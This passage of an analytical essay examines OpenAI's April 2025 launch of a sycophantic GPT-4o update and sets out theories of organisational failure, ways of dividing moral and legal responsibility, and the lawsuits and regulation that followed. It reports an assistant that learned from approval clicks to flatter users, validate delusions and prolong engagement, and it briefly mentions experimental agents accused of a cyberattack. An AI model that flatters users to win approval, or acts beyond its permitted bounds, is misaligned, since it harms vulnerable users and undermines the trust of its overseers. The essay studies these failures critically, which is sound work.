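On this theory, OpenAI's staff would have come to believe sincerely that a useful assistant is one that people return to. The change in attitudes at the company gives this some support, since researchers questioned usage tracking in 2023 and return rates helped decide a launch two years later. Employees who believed this would see no conflict between serving users and raising return rates, so urging them to put users first would not change what they did.

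Staff may also have just found the figure informative, as it often is. The Model Behavior team had not adopted the same standard and still judged HH by how it talked. Outsiders publish law school rankings, whereas OpenAI chose its own dashboards and could change them. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena's are a closer parallel to those rankings.

### When not knowing is useful

The theories so far attribute OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test to limited attention. The sociologist Linsey McGoey suggests another possibility, that ignorance can be an advantage. In *The logic of strategic ignorance* (2012), she studied how the US Food and Drug Administration licensed Ketek, an antibiotic later linked to liver failure. Physicians, regulators and manufacturers often competed over who could claim to have known least about a drug's safety and effectiveness. Not having known helps people deny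 liability after a crisis.

According to the University of Essex's *Ignorance should be no defence when things go wrong* (2019), McGoey distinguishes between suppressing an inconvenient truth and refusing to ask the right questions. As an example of suppression, McGoey cites pressure from Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, to halt an investigation into bribery at the defence company BAE Systems. Refusing to ask is much harder to prove, because there is no halted inquiry to serve as evidence. McGoey's *The Unknowers* (2019) traces the "Ostrich Instruction", the legal idea that deliberate ignorance is no excuse, back to the 1860s.

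A simple calculation helps to separate an oversight from a convenience. For a team that wants to make the right decision,

value of a test = probability that it prevents a mistake × cost of the mistake − cost of the test

If a test takes two days of work and has a 10% chance of preventing a mistake that would waste 100 days, it saves eight days on average. A team that fails to run such a test has overlooked something or is badly organised. But a team that intends to launch whatever the result gains nothing from the test, and may be worse off for running it, because a bad score would put on record that the team knew about the fault.

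Some facts fit the less charitable reading. OpenAI had discussed the risk, written a rule against the behaviour, and could have tested for it with questions other researchers had published years before. If HH had scored high for sycophancy, managers would have had to choose between delaying a popular update and knowingly breaking the company's own rule. Without a score, they could treat the testers' doubts as a matter of taste.

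Other facts suggest that OpenAI did not choose to remain ignorant. Staff were building tests for sycophancy, which a company determined not to know about it would probably not have had them do. OpenAI also did not use its ignorance as an alibi in the way McGoey describes. Its statement that it had no test and that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" sounds like a defence, but in the same post it disclosed that it had discussed the risk and overruled testers' doubts, and it called the launch the wrong decision. On this evidence, the oversight was probably not deliberate, even though it was convenient.

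That judgement applies only to April 2025. Once a company has used a test for a fault, its later failure to measure that fault is harder to attribute to inattention. OpenAI's system card of August 2026 has no sycophancy score. If the company still runs the test internally, it has results that it hasn't published. If it has stopped, that would be sensible if every model now passes, but stopping just as it makes its assistant warmer would fit McGoey's theory well.

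### Records that would decide between the theories

These theories overlap, and several could be true at once. The public record can't separate them, but OpenAI's internal records probably could.

| Explanation | Records to examine | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral calculation | Analyses of HH's A/B test | Staff credited the return rate to flattery and chose HH for that reason | Staff credited other improvements |
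| Unanticipated consequences | Forecasts from before the thumbs reward was added | No one expected more flattery | Someone warned that this weight would cause it |
| Normalisation of deviance | Testers' notes on earlier GPT-4o updates | The same complaint recurs, and colleagues call it acceptable each time | The complaint first appears with HH |
| Structural secrecy | Testers' messages and the summary that managers read | The messages mention sycophancy and the summary doesn't | Managers read the messages |
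| Attention to one goal at a time | Dated targets for the teams that approve launches | Sycophancy gets a limit after the outcry and loses it when growth slows | Both targets stay in force together |
| Corrupted measure | Thumbs-up rates and expert grades for successive versions | The two diverge once clicks influence training | They go on rising together |
| Changed idea of quality | Planning documents from 2022 onwards | Return visits gradually replace other definitions of "useful" | Other definitions keep their influence over launches |
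| Useful ignorance | Requests for a sycophancy test | A manager refused because a bad result could delay a launch | The work was under way and simply unfinished |

Vaughan had records of this kind for NASA, and they overturned both the commission's view and her own. Interviews alone are less reliable, because people may be unable to describe the pressures on them, and they reconstruct their reasons afterwards. The same limits apply to what employees told the *New York Times* and to OpenAI's own posts.

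### Hindsight

Anyone who now reads that testers found HH slightly "off" knows what happened next. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that such knowledge distorts judgement. He gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely, on the facts given, than people who hadn't been told, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

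The managers at OpenAI had a lot of other information. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that a company checks hundreds of signals before a release, and says that models often feel odd in ways that are hard to pin down. Testers can't always tell whether a model is bad or they have just convinced themselves that it is. For each update like HH, there may have been several others that felt off to someone but turned out fine, and those don't get reported.

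Suppose, using invented figures, that five out of 100 updates have a serious fault. Testers feel uneasy about four of those five, and also about 19 of the 95 sound ones. Their unease is therefore justified in four cases out of 23, or 17%. A manager who cancelled every launch that made testers uneasy would usually be wrong, so the decision not to cancel HH seems less foolish than it looks in retrospect.

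The same figures don't justify launching without a closer look. By the rule for waiting, a 17% chance of a serious fault justifies a short delay if a bad launch would do more than about six times as much harm as the delay. The hindsight objection is therefore a good defence against the charge that managers ignored an obvious disaster, but not against the charge that they didn't investigate. It also doesn't apply to the return to GG, because the fault was already public by then.

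Investigators could reduce the bias by giving independent reviewers the files that managers had before several launches, including HH, with the names and outcomes removed. The warning was clear at the time only if the reviewers picked out HH as needing more work and were less worried about the updates that went well.

### Explanation and excuse

Vaughan concluded that the Challenger launch was a mistake rather than misconduct. Because nobody in her account intends harm and every step seems reasonable, it can be read as clearing everyone of blame. That reading would be especially convenient for a company, which could blame its "process" and promise to improve it without naming anyone who had designed or approved it.

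Vaughan doesn't accept this use of the argument. She writes that punishment is appropriate and that people must answer for the harm they cause, but she objects to stopping there. If a company dismisses one manager and keeps the same targets, the next manager will face the same pressures. She also traces the causes up to the NASA leaders, members of Congress and government officials who took no part in the teleconference but whose bargains had put the engineers under pressure to fly.

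For OpenAI, the equivalent step is to ask who could have changed each condition that made the launch seem reasonable. Someone decided to count return rates in launch decisions, to treat testers' views as advisory, and to let work on emotional reliance stay outside the release process. None of these choices required bad intentions, but the people who made them had more power over the outcome than a tester or an engineer who adjusted one reward signal.

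Vaughan's remedies therefore concern the organisation. She suggests that regulators make executives match their goals to the resources they provide, and that inspectors visit often enough to see how people really work. Outsiders miss a lot, but they may notice what insiders have stopped seeing. Even without knowing any machine learning, an inspector at OpenAI in April 2025 might have asked why a rule in the Model Spec had no test.

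An organisational explanation is also a much weaker excuse once the organisation has heard it. NASA already had the commission's findings on Challenger when it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after what the publisher of Vaughan's book calls a similar decision-making process. OpenAI wrote its own diagnosis in May 2025 and admitted that it had given favourable numbers more weight than its testers' judgement. If it launches another sycophantic model in the same way, its managers will not be able to say they had no way to recognise the pattern.

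## How responsibility should be divided

Many people helped set the conditions for the April 2025 launch: the users who clicked thumbs up, the engineers who turned those clicks into a reward, the testers who felt uneasy, the managers who went ahead, and the executives who had decided which figures mattered. Nearly all of them can point to someone who contributed more.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials. He proposed judging each official separately, holding him responsible to the extent that his act or omission helped cause the outcome and he didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is a poor excuse, though, if the official should have found out. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that can punish a leader for things he had no way of knowing. He also rejected blaming the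 whole group, because that ignores large differences between its members.

Even deciding who caused the flattery is difficult. In the invented example of amplification, three changes each moved the reward gap by +0.05, and together they raised flattery from 20% to 25%. With only two of them, training would have reduced flattery to 17%. Each engineer can truthfully say that his change was harmless by itself, yet the rise needed all three. A fourth change of the same size would raise flattery to 36%, and removing any one of the four would still leave it at 25%, so each engineer could also say that flattery would have risen without him. Thompson didn't accept this kind of excuse. If it cleared one engineer, it would clear all four, and none of them would have helped to cause the result they produced together.

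### Machines that nobody can fully predict

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who studies technology, argued in 1996 that computing makes the problem worse because many teams contribute to one program, developers treat bugs as a fact of life, people blame "the computer", and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it. AI assistants involve even more people. For example, Tülu 3's developers trained it on answers from GPT-4o, so OpenAI's raters may have influenced a model they had never heard of.

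Andreas Matthias made the more radical argument in 2004 that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can know what it will do and can make it do something else. A programmer who writes every rule by hand meets that condition. But a machine that learns from experience follows rules that nobody wrote and that its makers may be unable to read. Matthias thought it unfair to blame them for behaviour they could neither predict nor control, and the machine can't take the blame either. He called this the responsibility gap and argued that society must either accept it or give up such machines.

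Matthias's argument works best for machines that keep learning after release, so it fits sycophancy less well than it first appears, even though training can produce sycophancy without anyone asking for it. OpenAI had a trained version of HH, the April update, before the launch and could test it for as long as it liked. Developers can measure how often a model flatters people without predicting each answer. Stored memories come closer to creating a real responsibility gap, because the assistant's behaviour then depends on what someone has told it over months, but developers can still test with realistic profiles.

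Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, made the same objection more bluntly in November 2026 when he announced a lawsuit over a cyberattack by OpenAI's experimental agents: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). Launching a machine without checking it is a choice, even if the machine's behaviour then surprises everyone.

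### Whether a company can be responsible

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that a company can itself be a responsible agent. To be one, it must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and weigh the options, and have the control to pick one. Unlike a crowd in a lift, a company with procedures for gathering evidence and acting on it can meet these conditions.

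Their case rests partly on the fact that a group's decision can differ from its members' views. Suppose three managers must decide whether to launch a model, and the company's rule is to launch if a majority accepts each of three claims.

| | The fixed tests are adequate | The testers' doubts are minor | Users like it because it is useful | Would launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
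| Manager B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The company launches |

Every manager thinks the launch is a mistake, but the company launches anyway. (The votes are invented, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI decides this way.) We could blame the managers for not speaking up once they saw the result, or whoever wrote the rule for writing a bad one. But neither fault is as serious as the launch. If we could blame only individuals, part of the responsibility would disappear, and companies would have a reason to arrange their decisions to make that happen.

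List and Pettit want companies to be held responsible as well as the individuals in them. Blaming only the company can become a way of protecting the people who run it. Critics will object that a company has no conscience, and that fines fall on shareholders and staff who had no part in the decision. The objection has some merit, because fines are a clumsy tool. But a company can also respond to criticism by changing how it makes decisions, which is the response that matters most here. OpenAI did some of this when it tested GPT-5 for sycophancy in live traffic.

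### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose a café serves lettuce that its supplier didn't wash, and customers fall ill. The waiter who served it helped cause the illness but did nothing wrong. The supplier, who skipped the washing to save money, is blameworthy. The café's owner is answerable, because customers can fairly expect her to explain what happened and what she will change. She may also be liable for the harm and have to pay the customers' medical bills, even if she chose the supplier carefully.

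People often argue past each other about who is responsible for sycophancy because they mean different things by "responsible". Someone who says that OpenAI is responsible for its model's flattery may mean only that it should explain and repair the damage. The reply that nobody intended the flattery is about blame, so both claims can be true.

Answering for harm and repairing it can also require more than withdrawing a product. After a food recall, a company tries to reach the people who have already eaten the food. Georgetown Law asked how, after the rollback, OpenAI had told users that they had received the kind of answers the company itself described as validating doubts and fuelling anger. A public blog post would not reach many of the people who had ended a friendship or stopped a treatment on the model's advice.

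### Three tests for blame

Thompson's two excuses and List and Pettit's conditions suggest three tests: what the person knew or should have known, what they could change, and whether they had a reasonable alternative. Someone is blameworthy only if the answers to all three count against them. Even if a rater had guessed that his choices would make an assistant flatter users, he could not have prevented it. An executive who could have stopped a launch isn't to blame for a fault that no reasonable investigation would have found.

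Whether someone should have known depends on how hard it was to find out. This was far harder for a rater than for an engineer who could test the model. The table shows how the tests apply to the April launch.

| Party | Knew or should have known | Could change | Reasonable alternative | Share of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Their instructions and the answers in front of them | One choice among many | Prefer the accurate answer where they could recognise it | Helped to cause it; almost no blame |
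| Users | Few knew what their clicks would train | Their own clicks | None that would have altered the update | Helped to cause it; no blame for the update |
| Data and training engineers | That approval can favour agreement | Data, reward signals and their weights | Measure flattery before and after each change | Answerable; some blame for not measuring |
| Testers | That something felt wrong | What they reported | Write down examples and ask for time | Little or no blame |
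| Product managers | Testers' doubts and the usage figures | The timing, if the decision was theirs | Have someone grade a sample of answers first | A large part of the blame |
| Executives | The general risk and the rules for release | Targets, staffing and who could block a launch | Require a sycophancy test | A large part of the blame |
| The company | What all its staff knew together | Every stage | All of the above | Answerable and liable to repair |
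| Competitors and investors | That users tend to like flattery | Their own products and the terms of their money | Compete on accuracy; ask for safety figures | Little, unless they demanded growth at any cost |

The entries for managers and executives are provisional, because OpenAI hasn't said who approved HH. If an executive made the final decision, the executives' row should carry more of the blame. Georgetown Law also notes that on 15 April 2025, shortly before the launch, OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assesses before release. This removal probably didn't allow HH to be released, because flattering one person in a private conversation is a different problem from swaying a population. But only executives can make that kind of decision, and testers and engineers have to work within it.

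A user who clicks thumbs up is reporting that he liked an answer, and has no duty to think about how the company will use that feedback. But he is still responsible for what he does with the advice. The man who cancelled on his friend an hour before her lift to the airport can't excuse himself by saying that a chatbot approved. The flattery may make his conduct easier to understand, particularly if he was lonely or unwell, but he would still owe her an apology.

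Companies often cite competition as an excuse. A manager may believe, perhaps correctly, that a rival will win the users if his own assistant becomes less pleasant. This is compulsion in Thompson's sense only if resisting would require a far greater sacrifice than anyone could reasonably ask. Delaying an update by a week is far too small a sacrifice to qualify. Giving up a fifth of the company's users might qualify, and some of the responsibility would then shift to whoever could set a rule for all the companies.

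### How the verdict changes with the case

The same people can deserve different judgements at different times.

| | Unplanned bias in the training data | The April 2025 launch | Conduct after May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Approval can favour agreement, but nobody knew that these data would | The general risk and some testers' doubts | The fault, its suspected causes and the missing test |
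| Control | The data, the judges and the tests on the finished model | The launch date and the evidence required | Which version to offer, what to tell users, the rules for release |
| Alternative | Test the model before and after each stage | Check a sample and launch a week later | Warn users, retrain sooner, keep publishing scores |
| Main blame | Hardly anyone at first; later, developers who don't test | Whoever decided, and whoever set the release rules | Executives and the company |

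OLMo 3 is about the closest case in the evidence to Matthias's responsibility gap, because when its developers chose their preference pairs, nobody had yet shown that such pairs make a model give in. The developers are answerable for the result, since they chose the pairs and can change them, but it would be harsh to blame them much.

By April 2025, the people launching HH knew of the risk and had heard that something was off, but they didn't know how bad the model was. Their fault was failing to find out, which is less serious than launching a model they knew to be harmful. It was still serious because so many people used the model. If flattery in those few days seriously harmed only one in a million of its 500 million users (an invented rate), that would be 500 people.

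The balance is different for the return to GG, the March version. OpenAI had limited control in the first days, because its engineers needed a version they knew would run and every alternative had drawbacks, but it had almost complete knowledge. The reasonable alternative it most clearly passed up was telling users the truth about GG. It described GG as more balanced without adding that GG also flattered users too much and that a better model was on its way. The emergency became a weaker excuse with each month that GPT-4o stayed the default. Training GPT-5 to flatter less counts in OpenAI's favour, though releasing that improvement in August doesn't cancel what happened in June.

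### People who followed the process

There is a strong case against blaming staff who did their jobs as the company had defined them. An engineer whose reward signal passed every required check had not been told to look for flattery. The same signal would have done no harm in a different update, so blaming him for the outcome means punishing him for bad luck.

Blame also discourages people from reporting problems. Suppose five testers notice a fault, and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that someone reports it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If fear of blame cuts each tester's chance to 10%, the chance that at least one reports it falls to 41%. To encourage reporting, American aviation regulators usually waive the penalty for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a programme run by NASA.

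The argument for holding individuals responsible is that only people can notice when a process is bad, and if following it always excuses them, they have no reason to object. Thompson worried about officials who use their position to avoid blame in this way. Professional engineers and doctors accept duties that their employers' procedures don't remove, and it isn't obvious why people who shape the advice given to hundreds of millions should have no such duties.

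Responsibility depends largely on how much discretion someone had. No rule required OpenAI's managers to launch HH, and they could have asked for more evidence. "I followed the process" is therefore a good defence for the engineer, a fair one for a tester who reported his unease, and a poor one for anyone who was asked to use judgement. Executives can hardly use it, since they approved the process.

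Blame also comes in degrees. A manager who makes an honest misjudgement can reasonably be asked to explain it to colleagues, and perhaps to let someone else decide on the next launch. Public naming or dismissal should be kept for people who hid a warning, punished someone for raising one, or repeated a mistake they had already admitted. None of the published accounts shows that anyone at OpenAI hid a warning about HH.

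### How the law asks the same questions

Plaintiffs are now asking American courts to divide responsibility for chatbots' behaviour, using legal theories that developed around cars, drugs and polluted rivers. The requirements vary by state, but the main ones are roughly as follows.

| Legal theory | What a plaintiff must show | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The product is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or its risks outweigh its benefits, and the defect caused harm | Reasonable alternative |
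| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care and so caused foreseeable harm | All three |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a danger and gave no adequate warning | Knowledge |
| Deceptive practices | Its claims or omissions were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | Knowledge, mainly when setting penalties |
| Public nuisance | It unreasonably harmed something the public shares, such as health | Control, since a court can order it to stop |

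In law, a product can have a design defect that nobody intended. If every ladder of a certain model has rungs that crack, the model has a design defect, even though its maker wanted strong rungs. A court that treated an assistant as a product could therefore find emergent sycophancy to be a design defect without deciding what anybody at the company had intended. Intention matters more for punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant.

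For negligence, American judges have sometimes used a formula that Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A defendant is careless if

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

This is nearly the same as the rule for deciding whether to delay a launch. A test for flattery would have been cheap and there were an enormous number of users, so the formula supports testing even if any one user was very unlikely to be seriously harmed.

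Under the law, an employer generally has to pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause at work, so a plaintiff need not identify which engineer or manager was at fault. Some courts have gone further and combined what different employees knew. On that view, if testers knew that a model flattered people and analysts knew that vulnerable people relied on it, the company knew both. Other courts have resisted this approach because a company can then be found to have known something that no one in it understood.

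### The families' lawsuits

Adam Raine's parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in August 2025, and seven more suits followed in November. Relatives of people who had died brought four of the seven, and living users brought the other three. One of those users is Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter whom ChatGPT persuaded that he had made a mathematical breakthrough.

The plaintiffs allege that flattery was part of the design. Brooks's lawyers claim in the Tech Justice Law *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) that OpenAI and Sam Altman made ChatGPT "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" while knowing that it would cause some users depression and psychosis. A petition to have the eight cases heard together alleges "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions", alongside stored memories, humanlike mannerisms and a tendency to prolong conversations.

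The dates of the cases complicate the claims about sycophancy. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before HH came out, so HH can't have contributed to his death. OpenAI's admissions about HH may help his parents show how the company reviewed its models, but his parents need other evidence about the version he used. Brooks's long conversation took place in May, after the rollback, so his case concerns the model that OpenAI kept running after it had publicly described the fault. The company's knowledge is easiest to prove for that period.

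Judge Stephen Murphy approved the petition in February 2026. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists twelve cases, including Raine, and pauses them until a judge is assigned to manage the group. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and another plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July and that lawyers expected 50 or more. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is now also a defendant.

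These rulings settle who hears the cases and how. So does an April 2026 federal decision in a related suit about a man who killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that similar cases in state court were not enough reason to dismiss or pause the suit. No trial date has been reported for the coordinated cases. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), the families are still learning whether they can hold the company legally responsible.

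### The states' lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI, and Altman personally, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) uses all five theories in the table and adds gross negligence and fraud. It alleges that ChatGPT affirms whatever people tell it, that this behaviour is "purposeful", and that OpenAI makes money from it because people talk for longer, provide more training data and buy more expensive subscriptions.

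The complaint supports this with figures from two analyses. The Washington Post analysed 47,000 conversations and found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. The Brooks figures are alarming because we know his theory was nonsense. The ten-to-one ratio is much weaker evidence, since it doesn't separate inappropriate agreement from agreement with people who were right.

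Florida also describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI introduced in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with research that had found sycophancy in several companies' models by 2023. Georgetown Law notes that no single feature or button turns it on or off. The evidence would better fit a claim that OpenAI knew its models tended to be sycophantic, strengthened that tendency through a careless choice of rewards and launched without testing. That might be enough for negligence.

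The claim against Altman raises the problem of many hands. Company officers are usually liable only for wrongs they took part in. Florida alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went ahead and overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Its specific example is the original release of GPT-4o in 2024, for which OpenAI allegedly cut months of testing to a week. Even if a court accepted all of that, it would need separate evidence of what he knew and decided in April 2025.

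Florida's complaint is vaguest about alternative designs. The state alleges that OpenAI could have built a chatbot without the harmful features and listened to its own scientists. GPT-5 would be a more convincing example, because OpenAI reported that it was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o. A company might object that using an improvement as evidence against it discourages improvement, and courts often bar such evidence for that reason. But California's Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that the state's bar doesn't cover strict liability claims, such as design defect.

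Eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI on 14 October, in separate suits that share lawyers and long passages of text. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). As a secondary point, they cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and dependence. Arizona also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate compassion and prolong conversations, including with minors (Open Magazine, *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*, 2026).

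This approach avoids some of the difficulty of proving what flattery did to a particular person, because a state that alleges deception can focus on what the company told the public and what it knew at the time. Florida's consumer law, for example, allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the defendant knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. In a narrow claim, a state could compare OpenAI's public description of GG as "more balanced" with Altman's remark that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic.

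The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges unfair competition and public nuisance over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state claims that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and that a culture of putting growth before safety led to it. A court that accepts this reasoning about runaway agents might more readily accept it about flattery, although a cyberattack is a far more obvious wrong than undeserved praise.

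### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI denies liability. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines, it said Adam had broken its terms of use and ChatGPT had directed him towards help more than 100 times. Those referrals are relevant to whether the company took care, but they don't rule out sycophancy, because an assistant can recommend a helpline and validate someone's despair in the same conversation.

A broader argument is that product law doesn't apply. OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), which also discusses two other possible defenses. The First Amendment protects speech, and Section 230, a federal law, protects websites from liability for what other people post. Section 230 looks like an awkward fit because ChatGPT writes its own answers.

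Character.AI, a companion service, made similar arguments in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over another teenager's death. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes the company's position that product liability doesn't apply to a service or "intangible content and ideas". In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. She declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech (also discussed in National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. Sycophancy is hard to classify under that distinction because a tendency to agree with everyone is part of the design, but users encounter it only through what the chatbot says.

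Social media companies have faced the same problem. A California judge rejected their Section 230 defence in November 2025 and sent three claims about harm to young users to a jury, as Atkins (2025) reports in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*. Those cases concern features such as endless feeds, which are easier to separate from content than a chatbot's manner of responding is.

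In a case about a mass shooting, OpenAI has also argued that it could not have foreseen what a user would do and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the crime, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument is stronger there than it would be for sycophancy, because one man's crime is hard to predict, while OpenAI had written in its own rules that flattery was a danger to users.

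### Proving that flattery caused the harm

Causation may be the plaintiffs' hardest problem. Many people who suffer a crisis while using ChatGPT would have suffered one anyway. If researchers could compare similar users of a flattering model and a franker one, they could calculate

share of cases due to flattery = (rate with flattery − rate without) ÷ rate with flattery

Suppose serious crises affect three in 100,000 users of the flattering model and two in 100,000 users of the franker one. Flattery then accounts for a third of the cases. In a civil suit, a plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant's fault more likely than not caused the injury, so these statistics alone would not win the case for anyone. Yet with 500 million users, flattery would have caused 5,000 crises. (The rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.)

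The families have the conversations, which are better evidence than statistics, especially when a transcript shows the assistant talking someone out of his doubts about a delusion. Even then, a jury has to imagine what he would have done if the assistant had answered more frankly. State suits partly avoid this problem, and so would a regulator who could require tests before anyone was hurt.

Adding warnings in response to the failure that several plaintiffs allege probably wouldn't prevent much harm, since labelling advice as an AI's did not reduce its influence in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. A company that knows this can't meet its responsibility with a warning in small print if it could have made the assistant less sycophantic.

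### Rules about flattery and engagement

Regulators have begun to ask about the behaviour directly. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into AI companions and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain, among other things, how they make money from users' engagement. That December, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and asked for outside audits. Neither step created a binding limit on flattery. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and regular reminders for minors to take a break. These requirements address some of the consequences of an over-agreeable companion but don't limit how readily it agrees with users.

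The European Union's AI Act addresses intention more directly. It bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A company could therefore break the law without intending the distortion. But the ban includes the word "purposefully", and a lawyer for a company whose model learned to flatter from thumbs-up clicks would rely on it.
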